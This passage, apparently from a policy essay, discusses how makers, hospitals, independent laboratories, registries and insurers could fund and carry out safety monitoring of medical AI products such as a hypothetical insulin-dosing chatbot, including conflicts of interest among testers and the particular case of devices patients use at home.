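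A fixed monitoring requirement would therefore favor large companies. The FDA could let small makers review fewer conversations because a fault would reach fewer people, but each patient would then be using a product whose error rate the maker knew less precisely. Capping the number of users at first would be a safer concession.

Hospitals would still bear some of the cost if manufacturers were responsible for monitoring. The American Hospital Association says vendors have often passed FDA application fees on to users through higher prices, and they could do the same with monitoring costs. Hospitals would still be better off than hiring their own reviewers, because the manufacturer would spread the cost of one set of reviews across all its customers.

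The association also wants several federal departments to work together to provide training, technical assistance and possibly grants to the hospitals least able to evaluate AI. This would help rural hospitals use AI as well as monitor it. But if the grants paid for checks that the maker should have done, taxpayers would be covering part of the cost of a commercial product.

### Registries and independent testing

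Shared monitoring could reduce the duplication. In 2024, the American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects results from AI products at participating sites. It compares these results with the radiologists' reports and lets each site compare its figures with those of other sites. This works well in radiology because a radiologist reports on nearly every scan anyway. No one independently assesses each of the insulin chatbot's replies, so a registry for chatbots would have to pay clinicians to do so.

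Independent laboratories could run the tests instead. In a *JAMA* article published online in December 2023, Nigam Shah and colleagues, including officials from the FDA and the federal health IT office, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to evaluate health AI. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, began planning to certify such laboratories. A laboratory could hide its test questions from device makers, but it would need hospitals to share their records to learn about injuries.

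Several Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that the arrangement could let large companies and hospital systems judge smaller competitors. This concern is reasonable. A university hospital that sells its own AI tools should not also test a rival's, and a laboratory that gets most of its income from one technology company may hesitate to fail that company's model. The coalition's draft certification rules would have made laboratories disclose such conflicts. Disclosure helps buyers interpret test results, but the laboratories would still have a reason to be biased.

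Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the tester. In Europe, makers of higher-risk devices choose and pay the private company that certifies their devices. One such company, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French manufacturer PIP for years while PIP was filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. PIP hid the fraud from its inspectors, so payment was not the only problem, but an inspector has less reason to look for violations if doing so could lose it a client.

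Pollution auditing offers good evidence that different payment rules can help. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

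The FDA could try something similar if it had the authority. Makers would pay into a fund according to their sales, the fund would assign a laboratory to each device, and a second laboratory would repeat a few of the tests. Judging a chatbot's advice is more subjective than measuring smoke, so the results might not be as strong. The repeated tests would show how much of the disagreement between laboratories came from judgment rather than carelessness or bias.

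Device companies have paid for shared evidence before. An agreement on user fees for 2018 to 2022 set aside about $30 million for the National Evaluation System for health Technology, which helps companies and the FDA use data from ordinary care. In return, industry got seats on its governing committee. That arrangement is acceptable for a body that organizes data, but if a body decides whether a product has become unsafe, it would be better for companies to fund it without having seats.

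Shared bodies also need to learn about incidents, but hospitals may not want to describe them in documents that a patient's lawyer could obtain. Federal law protects reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, which collect and analyze information about errors. This protection encourages hospitals to be candid, but the maker and the FDA may never see the details. A patient safety organization could share some of what it learns by publishing patterns without naming hospitals, such as a warning that three hospitals had reported the same chatbot misreading glucose units.

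### Devices that patients use at home

Most of these arrangements stop working if a patient buys the insulin chatbot herself, because no hospital has chosen the product, tested it or agreed to watch for problems. The AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and organizations, but in this case only the developer is left. According to the FDA's summary of the 2024 meeting, committee chair Ami Bhatt had already stressed that many generative AI devices reach consumers directly.

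Injuries from such a product would be hard to distinguish from those that happen anyway. Andrew Geller and colleagues (2014) estimated that insulin-related low blood sugar and dosing errors led to nearly 100,000 US emergency department visits a year between 2007 and 2011. If a chatbot caused 200 more visits in a year, the total would rise by 0.2 percent. No one would notice unless emergency staff asked patients how they had decided on their dose.

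That question would cost little to add to existing systems. Geller and colleagues used data from a federal program in which trained staff read emergency records at a sample of hospitals. Those staff could also note any mention of an AI tool. Poison centers, which take calls about insulin mistakes at home and pool their data nationally, could do the same. Neither source would give a reliable rate for one product, but a cluster of similar cases would give the FDA a reason to ask the maker for its logs.

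The maker could also let the clinicians who treat its users know what the product has advised. With the patient's permission, it could send each dose recommendation to her regular clinic, or it could give her a one-page summary of the latest advice and the software version to show an emergency doctor. If the woman with ketoacidosis had shown such a page on Saturday night, the hospital would have had a reason to report the chatbot.

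Insurers could also monitor devices when no hospital does, because they pay for treating injuries and hold the claims records. Medicare's ACCESS program, scheduled to begin in July 2026, pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions, including diabetes, and ties full payment to patients' results. The FDA designed its TEMPO pilot to work alongside ACCESS, so some companies should have a reason to collect outcome data and a way to be paid for it. The choice of outcome matters, however, because a program that rewarded only improvements in average glucose could pay in full for a chatbot that recommended too much insulin. The extra insulin could improve the average while causing more episodes of dangerously low glucose.

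When patients pay for a chatbot themselves, their insurer may not know they use it, and only the maker has both the data and the money to monitor it. These patients cannot hire an auditor together, and few would know what to ask one. The case for requiring the maker to pay for reviewers it does not choose is therefore stronger for these chatbots than for products that hospitals buy.
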